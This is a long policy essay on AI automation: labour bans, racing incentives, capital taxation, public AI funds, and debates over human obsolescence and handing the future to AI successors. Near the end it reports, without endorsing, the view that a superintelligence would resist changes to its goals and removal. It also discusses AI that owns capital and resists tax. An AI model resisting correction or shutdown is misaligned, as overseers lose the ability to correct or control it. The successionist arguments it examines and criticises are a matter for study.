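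If jobs disappear slowly, workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They accept that this is "ethically dubious" and could backfire, since unemployed experts might help terrorists and angry voters might turn to authoritarians. They reply that societies usually allow firms to replace workers with machines, and that banning only the use of AI would let companies keep developing it until the ban collapsed and automation arrived all at once.

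They also answer the objection that AI would become dangerous before it caused mass unemployment. They argue that investors need to see profits before they pay for larger models, so companies have to sell their AI widely along the way. This is plausible, but AI companies can also earn money by making workers more productive, and the employment data up to mid-2026 show no widespread job losses. The gap for young workers has widened gradually, and Sterri and Skjelbred expect this kind of gradual change to prevent a revolt.

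Timing also matters because workers have to feel threatened early enough that a strike can still do damage. Hollywood's writers struck early enough in 2023, and after 148 days they won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. Such agreements limit how one industry uses AI and fall far short of a global ban on research. But they show that unions can win limits without first making their members' lives worse, which is a good reason to reject the most troubling part of Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy.

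### Whether rivals would cheat

A country that limits AI could fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose that two states each choose between limiting AI and racing to build it. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first, and higher numbers are better:

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. A therefore races either way, and so does B. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by limiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

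Inspections and penalties can change the result. If inspectors catch a cheating state with probability d, and being caught lowers its payoff by F, then the expected payoff from racing against a state that keeps its promise is 4 − dF. Keeping the promise is better if dF is greater than 1. For example, if losing access to advanced chips lowered a state's payoff by 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats. Aguirre's chip controls are meant to make that possible.

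Aguirre also disputes the payoff of 4. He thinks a state that built AGI first would probably lose control of it, or provoke its rivals into attacking before it could use it. If winning the race is worth only 2, each state prefers to limit AI if the other does too, but to race if the other races. If the probability that the other state will limit AI is q, limiting is worth 3q on average and racing 1 + q, so a state should limit AI only if q is above one half. Two governments that both feared AGI could therefore still race because they didn't trust each other.

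Real governments do not have equal payoffs. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a limit that held all laboratories at their current level would preserve that lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to the benefits of AI built within the limits.

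### What delay would cost

Amodei's reasons for building AI show how much harm a delay could do. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year, so if he is right, even a short delay could lead to millions of deaths that AI would have prevented.

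Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He replies that specialised tools could provide most of the benefits, and that almost everyone can still enjoy the rest if people wait until AGI is safe. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but not of people already dying. How much they would lose depends on whether medicine advances mainly through tools like AlphaFold, which the caps would barely affect, or through general agents that run whole research programmes.

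The case for giving up some wealth is stronger. In the example from Korinek and Suh's model, a society that stopped automating once machines could do 80% of tasks would give up a third of its possible output, but wages would stay near their peak instead of falling back to where they started. Aguirre cites Korinek's research for this reason. But no regulator knows how much computing power it would take to automate 80% of tasks, and a cap set at the wrong level could reduce output without keeping wages high.

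### A government that refuses to brake

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and its agreement with AI companies encourages outside evaluation, but neither limits what anyone may build. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any law they pass.

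Supporters of limits can still prepare for a president who wants them. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that if nobody prepares, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Building inspection technology into chips takes years, and engineers could start without anyone agreeing to a cap.

American states can also act, unless Congress stops them. Amodei wants any federal law on AI safety to set a minimum that states may exceed. States are badly placed to enforce computing caps, because they can't negotiate a treaty with China or prevent a company from training a model elsewhere, but they can regulate how employers within their borders fire people.

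## Sharing the income and protecting political rights once work is not needed

Laws that restrict firing can slow the loss of work, but a society could also let machines do the work and divide the output among its people. It would have to fund these payments and make sure that people who no longer earned their income could stop anyone from taking it away.

### How much there is to share

In the invented economy, automation triples output to 300, total wages fall from 60 to 30, and the owners of capital receive 270. A government could aim to restore workers' previous income or their previous 60% share of output.

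| Goal | Workers' income | Transfer needed | Share of capital income | Owners' income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 30 | 0 | 0% | 270 |
| Restore workers' old income | 60 | 30 | 11% | 240 |
| Restore workers' old share | 180 | 150 | 56% | 120 |

If the government only restored workers' old income, they would be no better off than before automation, while the owners' income would have risen from 40 to 240. If it restored workers' old share, both groups would have three times as much as before. Including the 15% of capital income that the government already takes in this example, the total tax on capital would be 26% to restore the old income and 71% to restore the old share. Many countries now tax company profits at around 26%, but no rich country comes close to 71%.

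With enough growth, even generosity by a few people could end poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, giving 1% of it to foreigners would be enough to provide everyone on Earth with $500,000. That growth would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months, but nobody knows whether an economy can grow that fast.

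### Cash payments

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has long supported the idea and helped to fund one of the largest American trials of cash payments. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published its main results on employment in 2024. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. The first group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group, and their employment rate was 2 percentage points lower. They used most of the extra time for leisure.

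Critics of basic income worry that people will stop working, and the trial suggests that this effect is real but modest. A drop in work would hardly matter if machines did nearly all of it. The trial couldn't show what happens when most of a country depends on payments. Its participants could still look for jobs, they knew when the money would stop, the people around them went on working and paying taxes, and the payments didn't depend on anyone winning an election.

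Alaska has more experience with the politics of sharing income. The state saves part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend, which has ranged from about $1,000 to about $3,300 in the 2020s. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. Alaskans could vote and were used to the dividend, but when oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld his decision.

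### Taxing spending, then capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public finance in the age of AI* that the best tax depends on who spends the money. At first, wages disappear but people still do most of the spending, so the government should mainly tax consumption. If a tax adds 25% to all prices, someone with 100 to spend can buy goods worth only 80, as if the government had taken 20% of their wages or savings. The tax therefore reaches people who live on old fortunes as well as those who work. It doesn't discourage investment, because an owner who reinvests profits pays nothing until she spends them.

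The drawback is that very rich people may spend little of their income. If the owners in the invented economy spent half of their 270, raising 30 would take 22% of their spending. If they spent only a tenth of it, they would spend 27 in total, and no tax on that could raise 30.

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage takes this problem to its limit. AI systems own all the capital and use much of it for purposes that benefit nobody, so the government has to tax capital directly. The question is how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow, as with a forest. Their simplest answer is:

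Tax rate = 1 − β

β is the value people put on consumption next year compared with consumption now. If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4%. For example, suppose an AI starts the year with capital of 100 and has 120 at the end, after spending what it wants on its own goals. People receive 4.8, and the AI keeps 115.2 to invest. In a variant where extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the best rate is about 11%. People then receive about 12.7 and leave less for descendants who will be much richer anyway.

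The formula assumes that the government can collect the tax and will spend it on people. But an AI that owned all the capital would have the means to resist, and the government would depend on the AI for revenue. The formula is useful for deciding how much tax to ask for, but not for explaining why the AI would pay it.

Korinek and Lockwood use the same two stages to judge proposals for taxing AI itself. They would mostly save a tax on chips or robots for the second stage, because it makes investing in them more expensive. A tax on what households buy, such as a chatbot subscription or a robot's cleaning service, suits the first stage, and governments could collect it through existing sales taxes. They would also tax monopoly profits heavily at any stage, because a company would still invest if it lost only the profit beyond what its investors needed. That excess is hard to distinguish from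 a fair reward for taking a risk. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which had no input into the paper.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* opposes taxing computing to fund a basic income. It argues that both sides of the debate rely on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. This is a good reason to wait before taxing every chip, but a weaker objection to a tax on profits, because that tax raises little if the profits never appear.

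### If AI companies move abroad

If companies used tax havens to put two thirds of capital income out of reach, the government in the invented economy could tax only the remaining 90. It would need a third of that to restore workers' old income, and it could not restore their old share even by taking all of it.

Governments have tried to prevent this by agreeing on a minimum tax for multinational companies. But more than 145 countries agreed to exempt big American ones after lobbying by the Trump administration, according to the economist Joseph Stiglitz's *Will Democracy Govern Capitalism* (Project Syndicate, 2026). Stiglitz wants countries to divide up each company's worldwide profit using verifiable facts, such as where it has its sales and employees. For an AI company with hardly any employees, countries would have to rely on sales. That might be enough, because the company can't move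 its customers the way it can move its headquarters and perhaps its data centres.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, wants everyone to receive a share of the profits of the global economy. In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, he warns that a country that tried this alone could lose so much capital that its economy collapsed, so he calls for an international agreement. He doubts that taxing the very rich would make them work less, because they mostly compete with each other for rank. Mukherjee and Bhardwaj report in *Super-rich tax can curb inequality without hurting private enterprise* that he told a conference in March that a tax could leave their ranking unchanged. But a billionaire who compares himself with billionaires abroad would fall behind if his country were the only one to tax him, which gives Basu another reason to want an agreement.

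### Public funds

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive part of their profits wherever the companies reported them. Norway's oil fund has grown to about $2.2 trillion. Hill and Menke point out in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the fund contributes more to the national budget than oil does. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year so that it lasts, and uses the money for public services rather than paying citizens a dividend.

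Hill and Menke report that Altman, Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and California Governor Gavin Newsom have proposed an American fund that holds shares in AI companies. Under Altman's plan, six companies, including his own, would each give the government 5% of their shares, together worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of these each year while share prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or around $400 a year for each American. If it spent 3% of the fund a year, as Norway does, each American would get about $70 a year.

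Sanders wants 50% of the shares, a stake he values at $7 trillion. At 3% a year, that would provide about $600 per person annually. Nobody could live on any of these sums. But Korinek and Lockwood value such funds as insurance, because the shares would be worth little if AI fell short of expectations and a great deal if it replaced human work. If the shares rose thirtyfold, Sanders's payment would rise to about $18,000. The companies would then be worth more than three times what the world now produces in a year, which could happen only in an economy that AI had transformed.

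Other governments have started more cautiously. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study a fund like Sanders's, but Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that nobody has decided who would pay for it or who would qualify. Canada is putting C$25 billion, about C$600 per Canadian, into a fund that may buy shares in Canadian AI companies. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* (2026) reports that individuals will be able to buy notes that share in the fund's gains and guarantee their money back. The notes are safer than shares, but people with no savings can't buy them.

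The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026) that the public has already earned a stake, because publicly funded universities and laboratories developed neural networks for decades before anyone could profit from them. She wants governments to change who gets the profits in the first place, since "by the time we try to tax a fortune, the money has lawyers." LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests one way to do this: making AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash, which would also give the public a vote in how the companies are run.

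Such plans are popular in polls. Stanciuc (2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*) reports that 69% of Americans support making the companies give half of their shares to a public fund. But polls don't show how support would hold up against an opposing campaign. In November 2026, Californians voted against a one-time 5% tax on billionaires after its opponents spent $378 million.

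### What the companies want

Altman's plan would leave existing shareholders with 95% of the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government with a large stake would have a reason to protect the companies. If it owned half of them on Sanders's terms, a safety rule that cut their value by a tenth would cost the public fund $700 billion.

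Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, supports progressive taxes, either on everyone or just on AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't back a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He and his Anthropic co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A tax would cost Anthropic money, which makes his support for one more credible than a promise of future generosity. Still, offering to share the gains also makes what a company is building easier to defend. Amodei describes these measures as ways to buy time.

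### Shares for each citizen

Korinek and Lockwood also discuss "Universal Basic Capital", in which people own shares in AI companies in their own names. A later government would find it harder to take these shares than to cut a payment, but people could lose them in other ways. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them in funds that collapsed, and a few businessmen soon controlled the largest companies, partly through later deals with the state.

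Ownership could become concentrated again even if nobody made a bad sale. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that rich people save more of their income and also earn higher returns, because they can hire better money managers. If two people start with equal shareholdings, and one reinvests everything at 8% a year while the other has to live on her dividends, the first holding will be 47 times as large as the second after 50 years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI advisers would give everyone the same return, so each person's share of total wealth would stay roughly fixed. That could reduce the difference in returns, but people who had to spend their dividends would still fall behind those who reinvested them.

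Altman suggested in 2024 that people might one day own a share of computing power instead of receiving cash. They could use it, rent it out or give it away. This would give people a resource that stays scarce after their labour has lost its value. But chips wear out or go out of date within years, so people would have to keep receiving new shares. Most people would also have only a claim on chips in somebody else's data centre.

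| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns the machines | Who can end it | If AI companies move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Whoever pays the taxes behind them | Existing owners | Any later legislature | Payments shrink if the taxes do |
| Consumption tax | Anyone who buys things | Existing owners | Any later legislature | It still works while the buyers stay |
| Tax on capital or profits | Owners | Existing owners | Any later legislature | Revenue falls |
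| Tax on computing | Owners of data centres, and partly their customers | Existing owners | Any later legislature | Data centres that leave escape it |
| Public fund | Companies that give up shares, or taxpayers who buy them | The state, in part | A legislature that sells the shares or spends the money | The state keeps its shares, but has none in new foreign companies |
| Individual shares or computing | The same | Citizens, in part | A government that confiscates them, or citizens who sell | Shares remain valid, but claims on computing depend on foreign courts |

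### Whether payments leave people in charge

Most of these plans would keep people comfortable without giving them control of the machines. Noreena Hertz (2026), of the UCL Policy Lab, calls what technology billionaires are offering "socialism from above", in which the billionaires keep the means of production and everyone else gets an allowance. She wants people to demand power over AI as well as a share of the wealth.

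Payments could also make politics more hostile if, as Duvenaud expects, groups that lived on them campaigned full-time for a larger share. Today, someone who wants a higher income can look for a better job without necessarily making anyone else poorer. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that policy could change from week to week depending on which group was winning, and that governments and companies might come to see people as "meddlesome parasites". He also imagines that it could become illegal in practice to argue for putting people's interests ahead of those of AI, because others would condemn this as prejudice.

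Alaska gives Duvenaud's argument some support. The size of the state's dividend has been one of the main disputes in Alaskan politics since it was cut in 2016, even though most adults there can earn a living. But every eligible Alaskan gets the same amount, so they argue about the total rather than about which group deserves more. A rule that everyone receives an equal payment would prevent much of the competition Duvenaud fears. The public would still have to defend the total against owners who wanted to pay less.

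### Whether ownership leaves people in charge

People who owned the machines would not have to ask for an allowance, but Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that they would still lose control. Like Duvenaud, he compares them to the landowning aristocrats who fell behind during the Industrial Revolution. He gives five reasons:

- The most valuable kind of capital changes. Land gave way to factories, and today's shares could give way to AI systems and computing power.
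- Nobody can invest in everything. New companies bring much of the growth, and outsiders often can't buy shares in them early on.
- Owners can't capture all the value their capital creates, because they don't know exactly how much others would pay to use it.
- Whatever they fail to capture builds up. If 1% of new wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls by half after about 69 rounds. If half goes to newcomers, it falls below 1% after seven.
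- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so they make most of the real decisions.

The first four reasons explain why some owners replace others. They don't show that property would pass from people to AI, because the newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were also people. Property could pass to AI only if AI systems could keep what they earned, and a law could forbid them to own anything. Millidge proposes a similar remedy, which is to prevent anyone from creating AI that can copy itself, trade and support itself without human control.

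His point about managers is harder to answer, because it doesn't require AI to own anything. A pensioner with shares in 5,000 companies has formal authority over all of them but can hardly name their directors. If AI ran the companies, she would understand even less about them. Millidge thinks people could become much richer during this process, and he expects their political power to last longer than their economic power. Ownership may therefore protect people's income quite well for a time but do little to keep them in charge.

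### Constitutional guarantees and AI advisers

Because political power may last longer, people could use it to write their rights into constitutions, which are harder to change than ordinary laws. A constitution could promise everyone an equal part of a fixed percentage of output, since a fixed sum would become trivial as the economy grew. In the invented economy, 10% of output would provide the 30 that workers need to restore their old income. The constitution could also reserve votes and public office for people and forbid AI to own property. Voters might not agree to this in advance. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to put a basic income in their constitution.

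The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in 1997 why written limits can restrain a ruler. Citizens who disagree about many things can still agree that the ruler has broken a clear rule, so they know when to resist together. But their resistance has to harm the ruler in some way. Since 1870, the US constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race, yet after federal troops withdrew, southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. A guarantee for people without work would need courts whose workings judges still understood, and soldiers and officials who could refuse to help a government that broke it.

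The loyal AI advisers that Duvenaud hopes for could also help citizens use their rights as owners. The pensioner's adviser could read the accounts of all 5,000 companies and vote her shares as she wished. She would depend less on its developer if she could compare advisers from rival companies and run one on computing power she owned. The legal duty to users that Aguirre proposes would also help, especially if a constitution stopped the government from making exceptions for itself.

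## Welcoming obsolescence, or leaving the goals to AI

Constitutional guarantees and loyal AI advisers are meant to keep people in charge of a society that no longer needs their work. Some philosophers and technologists would welcome human obsolescence, but they disagree about who should choose society's goals afterwards. Even a good argument for giving up work doesn't by itself justify giving up that choice. Suppose a city has some empty land and machines that can do any job. If the residents vote for a park and the machines build it, the residents are obsolete as builders but still set the goal. If an AI decides that the land would do more good as a data centre full of digital minds, and nobody can overrule it, the residents no longer set the goal either.

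### Danaher's two reasons

Danaher wants people to keep choosing their own ends, and he thinks obsolescence could help them do it, partly because society often demands things that are bad for people. His extreme example is a fit young man in Nazi Germany, who would have felt enormous pressure to fight. An older or weaker man was useless to the army and so had more freedom to resist, provided the regime left him alone. Ordinary labour markets also push people into careers and training they may not want, because most people have to work to survive. Danaher quotes the French writer Madame de Lambert, who thought that old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". Even a harmless standard limits people's freedom if others impose it.

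His other reason is that a "culture of obsolescence" may be the best way to live with fast technological change. If automation works as promised, its main drawback is that it makes people obsolete, and he thinks this is a serious problem only in a society that sees it as a tragedy. People could learn to value activities for their own sake. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that virtues get their meaning within particular practices. For example, a chess player can be brave, decisive and gracious even though nobody needs the result of the game.

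Danaher tests this on the example of Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his teens. After Albert has trained for twenty years, a robot arrives that operates far better than he ever will. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but says that Albert chose from the careers his society offered and grew up believing that a career was the main route to happiness. That may be why Albert chose surgery over law, but it doesn't explain away his wish to be useful to other people, which he might have had in any culture. Danaher adds that if obsolescence is inevitable, people would do better to embrace it than to rage against it. This is sensible advice about coping, but people who adapt well to a loss can still be right to consider it a loss.

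### Sparrow's objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that rapid obsolescence through human enhancement, such as genetic changes that make people cleverer, would be very bad for people. If the technology keeps improving, someone who has the treatment this year will fall behind people who have it next year.

According to Danaher, Sparrow argues that enhancement would give people fewer years at their peak and make them compete harder for jobs, while each generation would start with an advantage over the last. People would also regret not having waited for a better treatment, and children whose parents had chosen their genes might resent being born too early. A longer life could make things worse, since someone might live to 1,000 and be obsolete for 950 of those years. Enjoying a skill for its own sake wouldn't solve the problem, because it is hard to take pride in finishing a sudoku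 when everyone younger finishes it faster. Sparrow also doubts that social reform could remove these effects, because enhancement starts from the belief that people as they are ought to be superseded.

Danaher answers that machines are a more likely cause of obsolescence than enhanced people, and that losing to a machine hurts less. He compares two factories. One closes because nobody wants its product, and the other dismisses half its workers for poor performance. Both outcomes are terrible for the workers, but those in the first factory have good reason to support one another, while those in the second may become bitter rivals.

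This reply is strongest if machines come to outperform everyone, but the transition may look more like the second factory. In the American payroll data, young workers in exposed occupations have done worse, but their experienced colleagues have not. For some time, workers may also compete with people who use AI better than they do.

Sparrow wants regulators to slow the process. Danaher doubts they would, because governments compete for the growth that automation brings, just as companies compete for customers. He admits that his own proposal has the same difficulty, because a country that stopped admiring productivity could fall behind one that still did.

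### A life of games and the government behind it

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) thinks people should hasten their own obsolescence in jobs, since most jobs are bad for most people. He is much more worried about automation outside work, where he argues that the same machines could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention, manipulate people and turn them into passive recipients of whatever technology provides.

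Danaher compares two ways of avoiding this. In a "Cyborg Utopia", people merge with machines to stay relevant. He takes the idea seriously but finds it less practical and less attractive than it first appears. Merging with machines would also bring back Sparrow's problem, because last year's implant could become obsolete too.

Danaher prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people leave the necessary work to machines and devote themselves to games and other projects they choose. This needn't involve computer simulations. He builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole, for example, wouldn't be playing golf. Danaher also borrows from Robert Nozick, who thought that no single community could be ideal for everyone and imagined a framework in which people could form many kinds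 of community and leave any they disliked.

Such a life needs a government that can keep the power stations running, divide the land, stop one community from attacking another and protect anyone who wants to leave. Danaher's case for obsolescence also assumes that society treats its obsolete members humanely, which he concedes "could be a big if".

Governing can't be just a game, because a badly run ministry harms people even if its officials enjoy the work. Some citizens would therefore have to supervise the machines for the sake of the results, which is the attitude to work that Danaher hopes most people can leave behind. If everyone preferred to play chess, AI would end up governing. People would still choose their own hobbies, but AI would decide how to divide electricity between chess halls and hospitals. Danaher probably wouldn't be content with this, because he also thinks humanity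 should organise itself around large utopian projects, which someone has to choose.

### The case for AI successors

Other writers want AI to take over setting goals. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". He thought they would inherit human culture instead of human genes, and that people should make way for them as parents do for their children.

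Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can make everyone follow one plan for AI; that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works; that they won't stop at the human level; and that, over time, the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, even though the machines might displace them from existence.

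Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and advisory firm, wants people to build only a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. In his podcast series on the subject, which includes The Trajectory's episode *Joscha Bach*, he looks for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why people should insist on holding the flame if AI could carry it much further. He has said that, if anything, he would like AI progress to slow down so that it goes in the right direction.

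Put together, their arguments have three premises:

1. AI will probably take over the choice of the future's ends, whatever most people want.
2. Minds much greater than human ones may have greater moral worth.
3. Preferring humans simply because they are human is a prejudice.

The conclusion is that people should try to create a good successor and then hand over to it, not try to stay in control. With only the second and third premises, the argument would have to show that a handover is better than keeping AI as a tool. The first premise removes that need, because it leaves people only a choice of successor. But succession could be a disaster even if it were certain. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also criticises talk of inevitability, because it comes from technologists who present themselves as the only people able to keep everyone safe. Kulveit's objection that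 poor coordination need not be permanent also applies to Sutton's first step.

### How many people hold this view

Nobody seems to have counted the supporters of AI successors. The best reporting on them is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Its reporter attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

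Attendance at the symposium doesn't prove agreement, since the former congressman Brad Carson went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Other guests wanted to merge with machines or have posthuman descendants. Vox also mentions wealthy supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, but someone can invest in the computer company of the movement's founder without wanting humanity to end. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, in Today's General Counsel, describes an earlier event with about 100 guests, where one speaker warned against building AI before anyone understood consciousness.

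The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold this belief but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him and gives Google co-founder Larry Page as an example. At a party in 2015, Page argued that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a more common view. Many technologists reject replacement by AI but want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and then supersede ordinary humans. Musk's own position is unclear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader", a simple program that starts a more complex one.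 Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as support for replacing people, but one short post isn't enough to establish that he holds this view.

Enthusiasm for a future without people also comes from outside technology. Adam Kirsch's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* traces one strand of it to revulsion at what humans have done to nature. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the enthusiasm spreads partly because people who find the risks of AI painful to think about may be drawn to the idea that replacement is heroic or inevitable. That could explain why the view is popular inside AI companies, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

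### Worth, prejudice and consent

A machine can be extremely capable and feel nothing. If humanity handed the universe to AI systems that had no experiences, they might fill it with laboratories and power stations that benefited no one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander therefore looks for more than intelligence in AI successors. He would be readier to accept them if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. An interest in science wouldn't always count in their favour, because an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics to make them more efficiently.

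Faggella can agree that a worthy successor must be conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. This uncertainty is dangerous if people decide by multiplying value by probability. Suppose successors would have 1,000 times as much wellbeing as humanity if they were conscious, and none if they weren't. Someone who gave them a 1% chance of being conscious would still value them at ten times humanity, and would hand over the world despite a 99% chance of leaving it without conscious experience.

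The charge of prejudice is also hard to reconcile with the claim that greater minds have greater worth. Philosophers such as Peter Singer made "speciesism" a familiar accusation by arguing that equal suffering matters equally, however clever the sufferer is. If intelligence increased a being's worth, clever people would count for more than others. A successionist can avoid this by saying that AI would have deeper experiences, not just more intelligence. But people could accept that and still refuse to be replaced, just as homeowners have the right to keep a house that another family would enjoy more.

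Vox replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Bernard Williams made a similar point with a story about wise and kindly aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. He thought the only question left for a human would be "Which side are you on?" This kind of loyalty can be dangerous, because racists have also appealed to it. The claims of people already alive are a firmer basis for refusing to be replaced. These claims depend on people having lives and plans that others may not simply take away, and a conscious AI could have such claims too.

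In "Are Humans Obsolete?", Winner criticised Moravec and others who celebrated a posthuman future. He objected that a small group of enthusiasts was presenting its own hopes as humanity's destiny, when ordinary people had never had a say. His criticism is more pressing now that some of the enthusiasts work at companies trying to build superintelligence. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports polling in which Americans did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

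Moravec's comparison with children suggests a reply, since no generation asks everyone's permission before having children, who eventually take over. But children grow up among people who can teach them and share power with them for decades. Growiec expects one of a handful of unusual people, such as the head of an AI company or a political leader, to decide to launch a superintelligence on everyone's behalf. That person would probably be thinking about a rival who might do it first.

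### What humanity would want on reflection

A less drastic proposal is to let AI take charge but have it pursue human ends. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood Fred's wish would give him B. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to humanity as a whole, and wanted the AI to act only on wishes that converged after such reflection.

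Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a case in 2026 for handing over to AIs that pursue what is good. It responds to the worry that the result would be alien to human values by arguing that values will change enormously over long periods anyway, and that on many philosophical views the good is what people would want after ideal reflection. It also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern the nearby part of space and AI creates as much value as possible in distant regions. That would meet the objection about evicting people from their home, but only if the AI kept to the agreement after becoming far more powerful than humans.

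Growiec thinks there is probably an answer to what humanity would want, but that people can never fully know it. He argues that they always lack information, especially about what future technology will make possible, and that this limits their understanding of their own goals as well as their power to achieve them. A medieval peasant, for example, could hardly have had a considered view on gene editing. Growiec regards every religion and philosophy, including utilitarianism, as a simplified model of humanity's real aims. Each produces paradoxes when people treat it as the whole truth, so none would be safe to give an AI as its final goal. He thinks people are better at sensing that an outcome is wrong than at stating what would be right.

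He also doesn't know whose wishes would count. Over the centuries people have come to care about their whole nation and then about all of humanity, but their concern widened most when economies depended on skilled human labour. If that dependence caused the widening, their concern could narrow again once AI did the work. It could also extend to animals or AI systems.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were willing to obey them. Telling it to do what humanity would want on reflection seems to avoid this problem, but people would be unable to check its conclusions. If voters rejected a plan and the AI reported that they would approve of it after a thousand years of thought, they could only take its word for it. In practice, the AI would decide what counted as the human wishes it was supposed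 to follow.

Growiec can describe only one good future under superintelligence, in which it altruistically pursues humanity's reflective wishes and never puts its own control first. He can't imagine a concrete path to that future. He suspects that even a peaceful and prosperous version would be dystopian, because he believes humanity's wishes include a refusal to lose control. If so, an AI that followed them faithfully would have to give its power back. He admits he can't prove this belief, which he infers from how people behave now, when they need control to stay safe and healthy. They might want less control if they were sure of their safety and health without it.

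### A decision that nobody could reverse

Voters can repeal a bad law, but they could not vote out a superintelligence that resisted removal. Growiec expects almost any superintelligence to resist changes to its goals, because it could not achieve those goals if someone replaced them. Its makers would therefore have to be right the first time about whether it was conscious and what it valued.

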